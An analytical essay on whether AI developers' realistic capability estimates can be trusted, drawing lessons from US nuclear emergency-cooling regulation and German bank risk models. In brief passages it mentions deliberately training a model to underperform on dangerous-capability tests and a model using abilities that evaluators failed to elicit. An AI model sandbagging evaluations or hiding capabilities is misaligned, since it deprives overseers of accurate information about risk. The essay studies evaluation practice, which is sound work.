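# Developer incentives and trust in realistic versus conservative AI capability estimates

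## Conservative bounds, best estimates and the interest of the estimator

Developers of advanced AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking the computers that run a power grid. The results inform decisions about how much protection a model needs and whether to release it. The developer usually designs and runs the tests and interprets the results.

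A developer can report the level of ability it thinks most probable (a realistic estimate) or the worst case that the evidence doesn't rule out (a conservative one). The realistic estimate is more useful if people can believe it. But the developer has a stake in the result and outsiders can rarely repeat the tests, which raises the question of when its realistic estimate deserves belief. Nuclear engineers, bankers and pollution regulators faced versions of this question before AI developers did, and most of the vocabulary comes from nuclear engineering.

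### Three ways to state an estimate

A conservative bound is an estimate made deliberately pessimistic so that the truth is very probably no worse. A best estimate contains no deliberate pessimism. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by British nuclear operators, gives the example of a worker caught in an accident who might receive 15 millisieverts of radiation on the best estimate and 60 on the conservative one. If the limit were 20, the same plant would pass on the best estimate and fail on the conservative one.

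Best estimate plus uncertainty is a middle way between realistic and conservative calculations. The engineer runs the realistic calculation many times, varies the uncertain inputs within ranges taken from experiments, and compares the upper end of the results with the limit. With a central figure of 15 millisieverts, for example, the plant passes if the results run from 11 to 18 but fails if they run from 11 to 25. *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, guidance from the UN's atomic agency (IAEA), reports that regulators typically want 95% confidence that at least 95% of the results meet the limit. The agency still classes this method as conservative and reserves the word "realistic" for a best estimate with no quantified uncertainty.

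The Safety Case Forum points out that "best estimate" can mean the mean, the median or the single most likely value, and recommends the mean. The choice matters a great deal for rare disasters. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a model can do real damage, the most likely value is still "harmless", while the mean accounts for that chance.

A best estimate that is too low leaves a danger unaddressed, but a conservative bound that is too high can also do harm, because it leads to needless safeguards and delay. In a nuclear plant, excessive pessimism can send maintenance workers into radioactive areas for unnecessary inspections or delay the dismantling of a hazardous building. An AI developer that overestimates its model's capabilities may refuse to help legitimate virologists. Pessimistic assumptions also compound. If three factors that are multiplied together are each set ten times too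 high, the result is a thousand times too high.

For these reasons, and because pessimistic assumptions can cancel each other out or hide something important, the IAEA no longer suggests the fully conservative method, except where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited. That exception fits dangerous AI capabilities rather well. Engineers check their methods against validation data, meaning measurements from the real system or from experiments close to it. For an AI-assisted attack, measurements from the real system would have to come from an actual attack.

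### From a threat to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Getting from such a test to a decision takes six steps, and the developer makes choices at each one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the fullest account in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*.

A capability assessment starts with experts describing how a threat would cause harm and what currently prevents it. For biological weapons, they might decide that novices fail because they lack hands-on laboratory skill. The developer chooses which threats and obstacles to examine, and a model that doesn't help someone overcome the chosen obstacle may still help them overcome another.

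The developer then runs a test, which is nearly always a stand-in for the real threat. Nobody can check whether an amateur with a chatbot could build a bioweapon, but, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes, a developer can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. The developer could also give novices a harmless version of the laboratory work, with and without the model, and compare their success. Or it could show that the new model scores no higher on general benchmarks than an older one it considers safe. This benchmark comparison takes only days, but it relies heavily on the link between benchmarks and the real threat.

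The third step is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, repeated attempts or further training. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to match what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, which developers have to estimate themselves.

Turning the attempts into a score takes some judgment. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a capable model can fail because of a CAPTCHA or a rate limit. An evaluator can count that as a failure, or clear the obstacle and let the model continue.

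Next the developer compares the score with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that setting this threshold is one of the hardest parts of the exercise. One option is to base it on the performance of human experts. If a novice using the model does far worse than someone with a PhD in virology, the obstacle remains.

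A score above the threshold leads to the last step, the safeguards. A score below it supports a rule-out, the developer's finding that the model has not reached the threshold. The industry report describes companies that separate testers from decision-makers to shield the testers from direct project pressure. The decision-makers still face that pressure, since their job includes balancing "competing organizational priorities".

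### A model that solves 35 tasks in 100

Suppose a developer has 100 hacking tasks, and its policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model can solve 50% of them. The model tries each task once and solves 35. If the tasks are a random draw from a larger pool, the 95% interval for the model's success rate on that pool runs from about 26% to 45%. Even the upper end is under 50%, so the model passes as safe. The developer seems to have done what a careful nuclear engineer would do, which is to quantify the uncertainty and compare the worst end of the range with the limit.

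Now let the model try each task three times, and count a task as solved if any attempt works. Assume that each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.35. All three fail with probability 0.65³, or about 0.27, so the expected score is

1 − 0.65³ ≈ 0.73.

Two attempts would already have passed the threshold, at about 58%. Putting the ends of the original interval through the same formula gives roughly 60% to 83%, which does not overlap with the original interval.

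The independence assumption tends to give a high estimate. If the model can always do 35 of the tasks and never the other 65, further attempts add nothing. Real task sets fall between these two cases, so the three-attempt score should be between 35% and 73%, or higher if the model learns from its failures. The developer can measure it by running the extra attempts.

The interval was statistically sound, but it measured only sampling error and left out the effect of the developer's choice of elicitation. A bigger test would only have made the result look more precise. With 10,000 tasks, the interval would shrink to about 34% to 36% and would still not account for a second attempt.

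The right number of attempts to count depends on the threat. A hacker who sees at once whether a break-in worked can retry with almost no effort, so the three-attempt score is the relevant one. A novice with three contradictory recipes for growing a pathogen may have no idea which is sound, and each failure takes weeks, so the single-attempt score is closer to what matters. The threshold also has to assume the same number of attempts as the score. If someone chose 50% with single attempts in mind, a three-attempt score above it doesn't mean much.

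Developers make this choice differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight of them reported. Anthropic gave results for five attempts on long virology questions, OpenAI allowed twelve on hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind used between ten and fifty in its cybersecurity tests. The comparison lists no elicitation methods for the other five, which include Meta and xAI. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is only a claim about one testing configuration. Results also depend on more than the number of attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a case where better supporting software raised a model's success at exploiting a common software flaw from 5% to 71%.

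Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most capable models, promise to elicit capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. They also promise to add a safety margin for possible under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. In the invented case, a margin of 15 points would have triggered the safeguards. But signatories set the margin themselves, though they must justify it to the EU's AI Office, and a developer that never tried a second attempt has little idea how large the margin should be.

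### What the developer gains from each answer

A finding of dangerous capability costs the developer money. Safeguards take engineers' time and turn away some paying customers, and a delay helps competitors. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) observes that a failed safety evaluation can also hurt the company's reputation. It adds that companies might want to write the tests themselves so that they can shape them to their own benefit, possibly producing tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass.

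Developers also have a commercial incentive to give high estimates, because capable models attract business. Results on dangerous tasks often track a model's overall ability, so competitors who see them can learn that they are falling behind, as *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned. Customers and investors can read the same results. A company that calls its model too dangerous for general release is also saying that the model is very capable. If the safeguards already exist, classing the next model as dangerous also saves weeks of testing and earns the company some credit for responsibility.

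Readers can't simply correct for a developer's bias, because its direction depends on how burdensome the safeguards would be for that developer and that model. They can, however, check whether the model got as many attempts and as good a set of tools on a hacking test that triggers safeguards as on a coding benchmark quoted in a launch announcement. The two tests draw on overlapping skills, but the developer wants a high score on the benchmark and may well want a low one on the hacking test. The check is crude, but it needs only information that a developer could easily publish.

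None of this requires anyone to lie, although a developer could train its model to do badly on the dangerous tasks, and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that some might have an incentive to. Motivated judgement is a more ordinary problem. When Kapoor and colleagues had an AI agent build and publish a phone app, the software running the agent crashed. They counted the crash as an infrastructure fault, not a failure of the agent, and openly flagged this as a judgement call. They had no product to launch, but a team that does, and that faces twenty such calls in a month, may in good faith decide most of them in the way that suits the launch.

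A developer can bias an estimate with even less effort by stopping the search early. The developer in the invented case runs its 100 tasks once, gets 35% and accepts that as plausible. If the score had been 55%, the staff would have looked for leaked answers and grading errors. Every number they publish is true and each decision looks reasonable by itself, but the estimate is biased because they search harder after an unwelcome result than after a welcome one.

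Test logs and whistleblowers can expose fraud, and outsiders can dispute a judgement call if the developer discloses it. Stopping elicitation early leaves nothing in the record to dispute, so the best defence is to commit to an amount of elicitation before the first result comes in. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers may register their methods in advance, to prevent "fishing" for results and later changes to the criteria. It adds that a fixed plan is sometimes undesirable, because evaluators often discover an experiment's flaws only while running it. That's a fair point, but allowing changes to the plan also gives developers back the discretion that the commitment was meant to remove.

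### Why caution does not remove the discretion

Whether a developer can rule out a danger depends on how hard someone looked. This is a problem for the conservative approach, which treats a model as dangerous unless the developer can rule the danger out.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish only lower bounds. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may just mean that nobody has yet found the right prompt, tool or training, and evaluators have no principled way to know that their elicitation was as good as it could be. If developers applied this strictly, they could never rule out any ability, and the conservative rule would put every model in the dangerous class. In practice, they stop at some point and call the search sufficient, so the conservative rule as they apply it depends on a best estimate, usually unstated, of what further searching would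 find.

The industry replies that evaluators only have to be as good as attackers at finding a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse by people, since evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. But they think current evaluations fall well short of this standard, and that evaluators might not match a well-resourced state. They reject the reply when a model acts on its own, because the model might use abilities that evaluators failed to draw out.

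*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* allows for another approach, which is to measure what the model does now and extrapolate to its ceiling using the record of past gains from better elicitation. That would be the closest thing AI has to a best estimate plus uncertainty. But it needs a good record of those gains, and elicitation techniques change quickly.

The wording of a safety policy can hide how much its conclusions depend on how thoroughly the developer tested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's promise to run in-depth tests if preliminary ones "cannot rule out" a hazardous capability. The reviewers gave the developer half marks for showing that its elicitation is thorough enough, because it lists techniques without linking them to the efforts a real attacker would make. Under a rule like this, a weak preliminary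 test can miss a capability, and the in-depth tests are then never run. The phrase can also make a developer that hardly looked seem careful. A developer may say it "cannot rule out" a capability after months of work that turned up worrying signs or after an afternoon of inconclusive tests, and the safeguards might be the same in both cases.

Nuclear engineers call a version of this problem the "user effect". The IAEA warns that the output of a safety calculation is sensitive to the analyst's choices, and that the effect can be particularly large where there are no plant or experimental data to compare the output with.

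## How US nuclear regulators came to accept best-estimate analysis

Around 1970, American regulators had to decide whether emergency cooling would work in a new generation of large reactors, and they had hardly any experiments to rely on. They adopted a conservative bound, which became law in 1974. In 1988 they agreed to accept a best estimate plus uncertainty instead. The companies that stood to earn money from a lower estimate still did the calculation themselves, so the case is a precedent for trusting an interested party's realistic estimate.

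### Emergency cooling without test data

A reactor's fuel sits in long, thin metal tubes called cladding, and water flowing past the tubes carries the heat away. If a large pipe breaks, that water escapes, which engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and without new water the core can melt. The emergency core cooling system supplies that water.

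The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors at the time, had long relied on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity if a core melted. Larger reactors undermined that assumption. According to *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*, a history from the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC issued 38 construction permits between 1963 and 1969 for units bigger than the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant, which itself began operating only in 1969. In 1967 a task force concluded that a molten core could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed, so public safety now depended on a cooling system that nobody had tested at anything near full size.

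The AEC had been planning a test reactor for this purpose, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho, since the early 1960s. Weak management and a design change delayed it, and the AEC diverted some of LOFT's money to fast breeder reactors, which it badly wanted to develop. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers preparing for LOFT ran a series of small tests known as Semiscale. They heated a mock core with electricity, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the emergency coolant ran out through the break without reaching the core. The mock core was 9 inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor, and the layout was quite different, so the result didn't prove that real systems would fail. But the investigators had not expected it, which cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict such accidents.

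The AEC was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and here the two roles conflicted. Utilities wanted faster licences, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to back the breeder programme. The agency tried to keep the Semiscale results from the public and withheld them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem, it issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), these took effect immediately, and they could force plants to run at lower power. But news of the tests got out, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless". Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the group's doubts.

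Public hearings opened in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages, and the testimony exposed disagreements among the AEC's experts. The hearings led to small but, according to the NRC's history, important changes in the criteria. Their larger effect was to damage the AEC's credibility. In 1974 Congress broke up the agency and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC, which had no duty to promote the industry.

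### Appendix K, a conservative bound in law

The final rule took effect in January 1974 and has two parts. The first, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, sets the safety limits and is usually cited by its place in the Code of Federal Regulations, 10 CFR 50.46. The best-known limit is 2,200°F (1,204°C) for the calculated temperature of the cladding. Another caps oxidation at 17% of the cladding's thickness. Both limits were still in force in July 2026.

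The other part, *Appendix K to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, prescribes how to calculate the temperature. It originally required the analyst to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power and that radioactive decay produced 20% more heat than the industry's 1971 standard gives. The analyst also had to treat as lost all the emergency water injected while escaping steam could carry it out of the break, much as happened in Semiscale. Once a spot on a fuel rod had become too hot for efficient boiling, the analyst could not assume that such boiling resumed there during the initial loss of water, even if the calculated conditions appeared to justify it.

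These requirements gave a vendor less room to bias the result, but the size of the required margins was partly a matter of judgement. *Comments on Proposed Rulemaking on Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models*, submitted by the industry's trade association, NEI, quotes the NRC as conceding that the 1974 record does not appear to document why the power margin was 2%.

The industry soon argued that the rule as a whole was far too pessimistic. Kessler and Fader (1977) described a calculation that the reactor vendor Combustion Engineering had made for one of its own designs. The cladding reached roughly the 2,200°F limit under Appendix K's assumptions, but peaked 980°F lower when the most important assumptions were given realistic values. They attached no statistical confidence to the figure, and LOFT had not yet run a large-break test with a nuclear core. The NRC therefore had a vendor's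 claim that the danger was much smaller than the rule assumed, and few large experiments to check it against.

### What the experiments found

LOFT ran 44 experiments over nine years, ending in July 1985. It was a working reactor with a thermal power of 50 megawatts, a small fraction of a commercial plant's, and its designers scaled its volumes to imitate a common type of large plant. The NRC paid for the early programme and a consortium of ten countries paid for the later one. In the large-break tests, the operators drained the reactor through a simulated broken pipe and recorded the temperature of the cladding. They gradually approached the most severe conditions that licensing allowed, and in some runs they disabled part of the emergency cooling.

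*Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) reports that the cladding temperature stayed well below the licensing limit under all the conditions tested. Little of the emergency water escaped through the break, whereas about 90% had escaped in the earlier Semiscale tests.

The tests also showed that the fuel rods unexpectedly cooled early in the accident, while water was still rushing out, and abruptly lost much of their stored heat. The computer codes of the day could not reproduce this accurately. One worry was that the temperature sensors, which were attached to the outside of the rods, had caused the cooling by acting as fins. Experiments elsewhere showed that the cooling was real, although the sensors did lower the first temperature peak. The researchers traced the early cooling to the main pumps, which kept pushing water after the break. They then ran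 two tests in which they stopped the pumps at once and disconnected their flywheels, and the early cooling disappeared. Even without it, the cladding peaked at only about 1,480°F in one of those tests, in June 1982.

LOFT thus supported the vendors' claim that Appendix K was pessimistic, but it also showed flaws in their models. Leach and Linebarger noted in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* that the models predicted the fuel temperatures "only conservatively" and needed improvement. A decade later, Modro and colleagues found that newer codes calculated the flow of water fairly well but still missed the early cooling. Without the experiments, engineers would not have known that the codes were wrong about this or that the error was on the safe side.

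Tests in a small reactor could not show whether emergency water would get past the steam in a full-sized vessel. The United States, West Germany and Japan studied that question in a joint programme called 2D/3D, which included full-scale tests. When the NRC changed its rule in 1988, the programme had completed only one full-scale test of this effect, which showed more margin than the small-scale tests had suggested. A critic asked the NRC to wait for the rest. The agency replied in the Federal Register (1988) that further tests would only reduce the uncertainty, and that companies would have to account for that uncertainty in the meantime. The second point is stronger, because nobody could be sure in advance that the remaining tests would give favourable results.

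*Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988), a paper from the NRC's research programme, cites a study that removed five of Appendix K's conservative assumptions one at a time. The highest temperature in the later phase of the accident, when water refills the core, fell by about 700°F. Combustion Engineering's 980°F is not directly comparable, because the vendor had also relaxed the assumption about how the pipe breaks and had assumed that all the active safety equipment worked. Some of its extra margin came from assuming a milder accident, which research into the physics could not justify.

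This knowledge took a great deal of work to build. D'Auria and Galassi, in *Best Estimate Plus Uncertainty Approach in Nuclear Reactor Safety and Licensing*, count a few thousand experiments on model reactor systems worldwide and tens of thousands of smaller ones on single phenomena. Engineers used these experiments to develop about a dozen independent computer codes. Checking one code against the data could take several hundred person-years.

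### From Appendix K to a best estimate plus uncertainty

The NRC accepted best-estimate analysis in stages. In SECY-83-472, its staff told the commissioners in 1983 that the staff would let companies use statistical analysis to relax some of the pessimism in their calculations. The NRC's *Statistical Methods for ECCS Analysis* explains that this covered everything except the assumptions that Appendix K explicitly required. Companies could now replace the further caution they had built into their models with a calculated uncertainty. General Electric was the first to do this, and the NRC approved its SAFER/GESTR method for boiling-water reactors in 1985. In 1988 the agency still described uncertainty analysis as untried apart from General Electric's work.

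The 1988 rule removed the remaining obstacle by letting companies submit a realistic model or continue using Appendix K indefinitely. A company that submitted a realistic model had to compare it with relevant experiments, estimate its uncertainty, and show a high probability that the plant would stay within the limits. The rule did not change the 2,200°F limit.

The NRC argued that large safety factors had served the public well in 1974, when engineers knew little about emergency cooling, but that they could reasonably shrink as knowledge grew. It also saw some safety benefits in smaller factors. Operators would have more freedom to arrange the fuel so that fewer neutrons struck and weakened the reactor vessel, and engineers could spend their time on more likely accidents. The agency considered a large pipe break so improbable that the choice of method made little difference to public risk.

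The agency estimated that a plant able to raise its power by 5% would gain between $18 million and $127 million in present value. Westinghouse had 47 plants operating in the United States and said this accident analysis was limiting the power output of most of them.

NRC commissioner James Asselstine asked the public whether an independent group such as the American Physical Society should review the rule's technical basis, and whether the rule should include an explicit extra margin. The Commission decided against both. Most of the general comments came from the industry, which strongly supported the rule. One anonymous insider wrote that the rule was unsound and that experts inside the industry would be afraid to say so. The Commission dismissed the letter because it gave no specifics, which was reasonable given the lack of evidence, but it didn't address the claim that experts would be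 afraid to speak.

Two outside groups, the NRC's standing advisory committee and a peer group, reviewed the new uncertainty method, and both were generally favourable. Some reviewers doubted that the agency could demonstrate it successfully for every type and phase of accident.

The NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), known as Regulatory Guide 1.157, then set out the practical instructions. A best-estimate model should predict the average of the experimental data, rather than an extreme as a conservative model would. Analysts should generally not apply a formula outside the range of the experiments it is based on, and if they do, they must include the effect in the uncertainty. The result must stay within the limits with 95% probability, a figure the staff chose mainly because nuclear engineers already used it elsewhere.

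Even this calculation is only partly realistic, because the company still has to analyse the worst pipe break and assume that a piece of safety equipment fails at the same time. Mendizábal and Pelayo, who reviewed such methods for Spain's nuclear regulator, call the labels "conservative" and "realistic" a little misleading for this reason (*Regulatory Challenges Posed by the "Best-estimate Plus Uncertainty" Methodologies*, 2008). Both approaches start from a deliberately bad accident, but the realistic one then tries to predict what would actually happen in it.

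### The CSAU method, step by step

The NRC and its contractors developed a procedure called code scaling, applicability and uncertainty (CSAU) to show that companies could quantify the uncertainty. Boyack and colleagues divide CSAU into 14 steps.

The first six steps establish whether the computer code is suitable. The analysts specify the accident (step 1) and the plant (step 2), because a code that handles one combination well may fail on another. They list the physical processes and rank them by their effect on the safety limits (step 3), since quantifying them all is impractical. They then freeze the code (step 4), so that any change made after seeing the results leaves a trace. They assemble the code's documentation, including the source and accuracy of each formula (step 5), and compare the code's capabilities with those needed to model the accident (step 6).

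The next four steps test the code against experiments. The analysts choose a set of tests that covers the important processes (step 7). They decide how to divide the plant into blocks, or nodes, that the code treats as uniform (step 8), and they must use the same scheme for the experiments and the plant. Otherwise they could adjust the nodes until the code matched the experiments and then use a different scheme for the plant. They measure how far the code's predictions differ from the test results (step 9) and check whether the differences change with the size of the facility (step 10).

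In the last four steps, the analysts calculate the total uncertainty in the peak temperature. They estimate the uncertainty in the reactor's state at the start of the accident, such as the age and condition of the fuel (step 11). They then run the plant model repeatedly to see how much each source of uncertainty changes the peak temperature (step 12). They combine the effects, adding any known bias separately (step 13), and state the total as an error band or a 95% value (step 14).

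A team organised by the NRC demonstrated the method on a large pipe break in a Westinghouse plant. The agency wanted the exercise partly as practice for auditing companies' submissions. The method still depends on judgement, because experts do the ranking in step 3, and a process they rank too low may be left out of the uncertainty estimate. But they must write down and justify the ranking, so a reviewer can see what they left out.

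### Why 59 runs are enough

The original CSAU method combined the uncertainties using a simplified mathematical stand-in for the code. Most later methods run the full code many times with randomly drawn inputs and apply a statistical result that goes back to a 1941 paper by Samuel Wilks.

Suppose that 95% of all possible outcomes lie below some temperature *T*, which nobody knows. A single random run has a 0.95 chance of falling below *T*. The chance that 59 independent runs all fall below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. The chance that at least one of them reaches *T* or goes above it is therefore

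1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.952.

If any run is above *T*, the highest one is. The analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes lie below the highest of the 59 temperatures. With 58 runs, the confidence would be only 94.9%. The plant passes if the highest of the 59 temperatures is under 2,200°F.

The rule is attractive because 59 runs are enough regardless of how many uncertain inputs the model has or how its results are distributed. It also tends to overshoot, since the highest of 59 runs is, on average, above about 98% of outcomes rather than 95%. A company that wants a less pessimistic figure can do 93 runs and use the second highest, which gives the same guarantee.

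The guarantee holds only if the runs are independent random draws and the temperature varies continuously. Mendizábal and Pelayo also assume that all the uncertainty in the result comes from the inputs, and that deliberately pessimistic settings cover the model's imperfections. The formula can't be used to check these last two assumptions. If the input ranges are too narrow, or the code leaves out an important process, all 59 runs share the mistake. The interval around the invented hacking score in the previous section had the same weakness.

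The analyst must also accept the first set of 59 runs. If a company dislikes its result, draws a second set and reports the lower of the two maxima, its real confidence falls from about 95% to about 91%. If it reports the lowest maximum from ten sets, the figure is about 61%. The report would still show 59 properly random runs with nothing visibly wrong. A reviewer can guard against this by fixing the random draw in advance or by repeating the analysis independently.

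### The vendor calculates and the regulator checks

The NRC continued to leave the calculation to the companies. Under Regulatory Guide 1.157, the company shows that its code suits the plant and quantifies the uncertainty. The agency expected to receive only three or four general methods, each taking about one staff-year to review. Once it had approved a method, it expected to review each plant's results very quickly. The reactor vendors and plant owners therefore produced the numbers that determined how much power they could sell. Four arrangements made this tolerable.

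A company had to compare its code with experiments from different facilities and at different scales. Governments had paid for and published much of this work, so reviewers knew the tests too. If a company chose only tests that made its code look good, reviewers could ask about the others.

The NRC also had to approve the method in advance, which limits how far a company can adjust its approach after seeing an inconvenient answer for a particular plant. Bank supervisors later adopted something similar for banks' risk models. When one commenter suggested that fuel suppliers could reuse parts of another company's analysis, the NRC refused because it would not know whom to hold accountable if an error turned up.

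The NRC also had its own computer codes, developed at national laboratories. It wrote in the Federal Register that twenty years of experience had shown that independent analysis with independent methods was the most effective way to review a company's work. Such analysis is a much stronger check than reading a report, because a reviewer with a separate code can tell that a result is wrong without first finding the mistake that caused it.

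Finally, the Code of Federal Regulations requires companies to estimate the effect of every error they find in an approved model, and of every change they make to it, and to report these effects at least once a year. If the effect on the peak temperature exceeds 50°F, they must report it within 30 days. If the corrected result breaks a safety limit, they must propose immediate steps to comply.

Companies must add up the sizes of their errors, even when the errors are in opposite directions. If one error made the calculated temperature 40°F too low and another made it 35°F too high, the net change is only 5°F, but the sum is 75°F. That exceeds the 50°F threshold, so the company must report within 30 days. Outside commenters had asked the NRC to let errors offset each other, raise the threshold to 100°F, and require reports only for errors on the dangerous side. The NRC refused all three requests,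 reasoning that a large error in either direction raises doubts about the whole model. However, it had already raised the threshold from the 20°F used in earlier practice, and it admitted that the choice of 50°F was largely a matter of judgement.

Regulators need to hear about errors, as one found before the 1988 rule shows. Appendix K had listed the Dougall-Rohsenow formula as an acceptable way to calculate how quickly a mixture of steam and water cools a hot rod. Later research showed that under some conditions the formula overestimated the cooling, which makes the fuel look safer than it is. Several approved models used the formula, and the NRC let companies keep it in them because comparisons with the agency's own best-estimate codes showed that the models were still very pessimistic overall. But if a company made a change to its model that lowered the calculated temperature by 50°F or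 more, the company had to stop using the formula wherever it overestimated the cooling.

So a rule designed to be conservative had contained an error in the unsafe direction for years, and excess pessimism elsewhere had offset it. The NRC could tell that the excess was large enough only because it had a realistic calculation for comparison. The episode supports using best estimates to check a conservative method. It is also a reason to be careful about removing margins that seem larger than necessary.

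### Criticisms of the realistic method

The "user effect" that the IAEA warns about persisted as codes improved. *An Integrated Approach for Characterization of Uncertainty* (Pourgol-Mohamad, Modarres and Mosleh, 2013) lists the choices that remain with the person running the program, including the number and size of the nodes, the length of the time steps, the flow resistance of pipes and valves, and which of several competing formulas to use. D'Auria and Galassi add that the resistance values at bends and junctions alone can have a huge effect on the results. CSAU limits this freedom by requiring the same nodes for the tests and the plant, but two competent teams can still set up the same plant differently.

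Scaling is a harder problem because most experiments used facilities far smaller than a power reactor, and many used electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Regulatory Guide 1.157 rules out codes that cannot handle the change of scale if their predictions err on the unsafe side. Pourgol-Mohamad and colleagues argue that when the data come from scaled-down facilities, any estimate of the model's uncertainty will rest mainly on expert judgement. The final 95% figure looks equally precise whether or not it depends on such judgement.

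Companies also used the margin that research uncovered. The NRC acknowledged in 1988 that a plant that raised its power by 5% would operate closer to the 2,200°F limit, and that owners might install fewer or smaller emergency pumps. It considered the added risk negligible compared with the uncertainty in its risk estimates. In 1999 the staff also proposed relaxing the 2% power margin in Appendix K. *Revision of Part 50, Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models"* (Travers, 1999) states that the purpose was to "facilitate small, but cost-beneficial, power uprates". Companies may now assume a smaller margin if they show that it covers the error in their power measurements. Each step had a technical justification, but the requests served the companies' interests. A company has little reason to pay for research that might show a margin to be too small.

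The limits can be wrong too. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, a later proposal to revise them, cites research that found new ways for cladding to become brittle in a loss-of-coolant accident. A company could calculate the temperature and oxidation accurately and still compare them with limits that did not fully protect the fuel.

For many plants, the realistic method was not worth the effort. D'Auria and Galassi, who favour it, estimate that applying it to all the accidents in a plant's safety report takes about 200 person-years, and they concede that it never spread widely. The NRC had expected that some owners would see no benefit, because other limits already determined how much power their plants could produce. Those owners could keep using the old conservative calculation at no cost. Companies paid for the realistic method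 when the conservative one was costing them money, so regulators mostly received best estimates from the companies with the most to gain.

Some of the conditions that made these estimates acceptable could carry over to AI models. A developer could freeze its test method and have an outside body approve it before the results come in. It could be required to report, within 30 days, any error or improvement in elicitation that moves a published score by more than a set amount in either direction. Outside evaluators could serve the same purpose as the NRC's independent codes if they had enough access to the model, which proposed AI audits would try to secure. But AI lacks comparable validation data. The NRC relaxed its rule after thousands of experiments on physical processes that do not change from one decade to the next, whereas AI models change within months. Developers also usually write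 their own capability thresholds, so AI has no equivalent of the 2,200°F limit, which the regulator set and the companies could not change. A developer's realistic estimate today may well be right, but outsiders have little to check it against, so it has more in common with Combustion Engineering's 1977 calculation than with one approved under the 1988 rule.

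## Bank risk models and pollution audits

Nuclear regulators could not measure how much a company's financial interest shifted its estimates, because large pipe breaks almost never happen. Borrowers default and factories pollute every year, so economists have compared those estimates with outcomes. One group studied German banks, which estimated their own risks with models that a supervisor had approved. Another studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which hired outside auditors to measure their pollution.

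### Letting banks estimate their own risk

A bank lends money that mostly belongs to depositors and other creditors. Regulators require it to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay.

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, agreed its first rules linking capital to risk in 1988. It put loans into broad groups and gave each group a fixed risk weight. Corporate loans had a weight of 100%, so at the usual requirement of 8% a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, however risky the company was. Critics pointed out that this encouraged banks to pick the riskier borrowers within a group, because those borrowers paid more interest and the bank didn't have to hold any more capital to lend to them.

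Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let a bank replace the fixed weights with weights calculated from its own estimates. The main input was the bank's estimate of the probability that a borrower would default within the next year, and the lower this estimate, the less capital the bank needed. The regulators calibrated the formula on the assumption that these estimates would match actual default rates on average, so they wanted best estimates rather than conservative bounds.

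Before a bank could rely on its own model, it had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and the supervisor had to examine the model and approve it for a particular portfolio of loans. Afterwards the bank had to validate the model every year and adjust it if defaults did not match the estimates. As with the NRC's approval of reactor codes, the regulator vetted the method that the company used to do its own calculations.

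### Predicted and actual defaults

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested the banks' estimates against the German central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the model-based rules, but these were the largest and made about half the loans.

Supervisors approved portfolios one at a time, so for several years the same bank could have some loans under the new rules and others still under the fixed weights. The bank reported a default probability for both kinds of loan, but that number affected its capital requirement only for loans under the new rules. The averages for 2008 to 2012 were as follows.

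| | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actually defaulted | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The estimate was about a third too low when the bank's capital depended on it, and somewhat too high otherwise. The underestimation appeared in all five years, through a recession and the recovery, so the financial crisis alone can't explain it.

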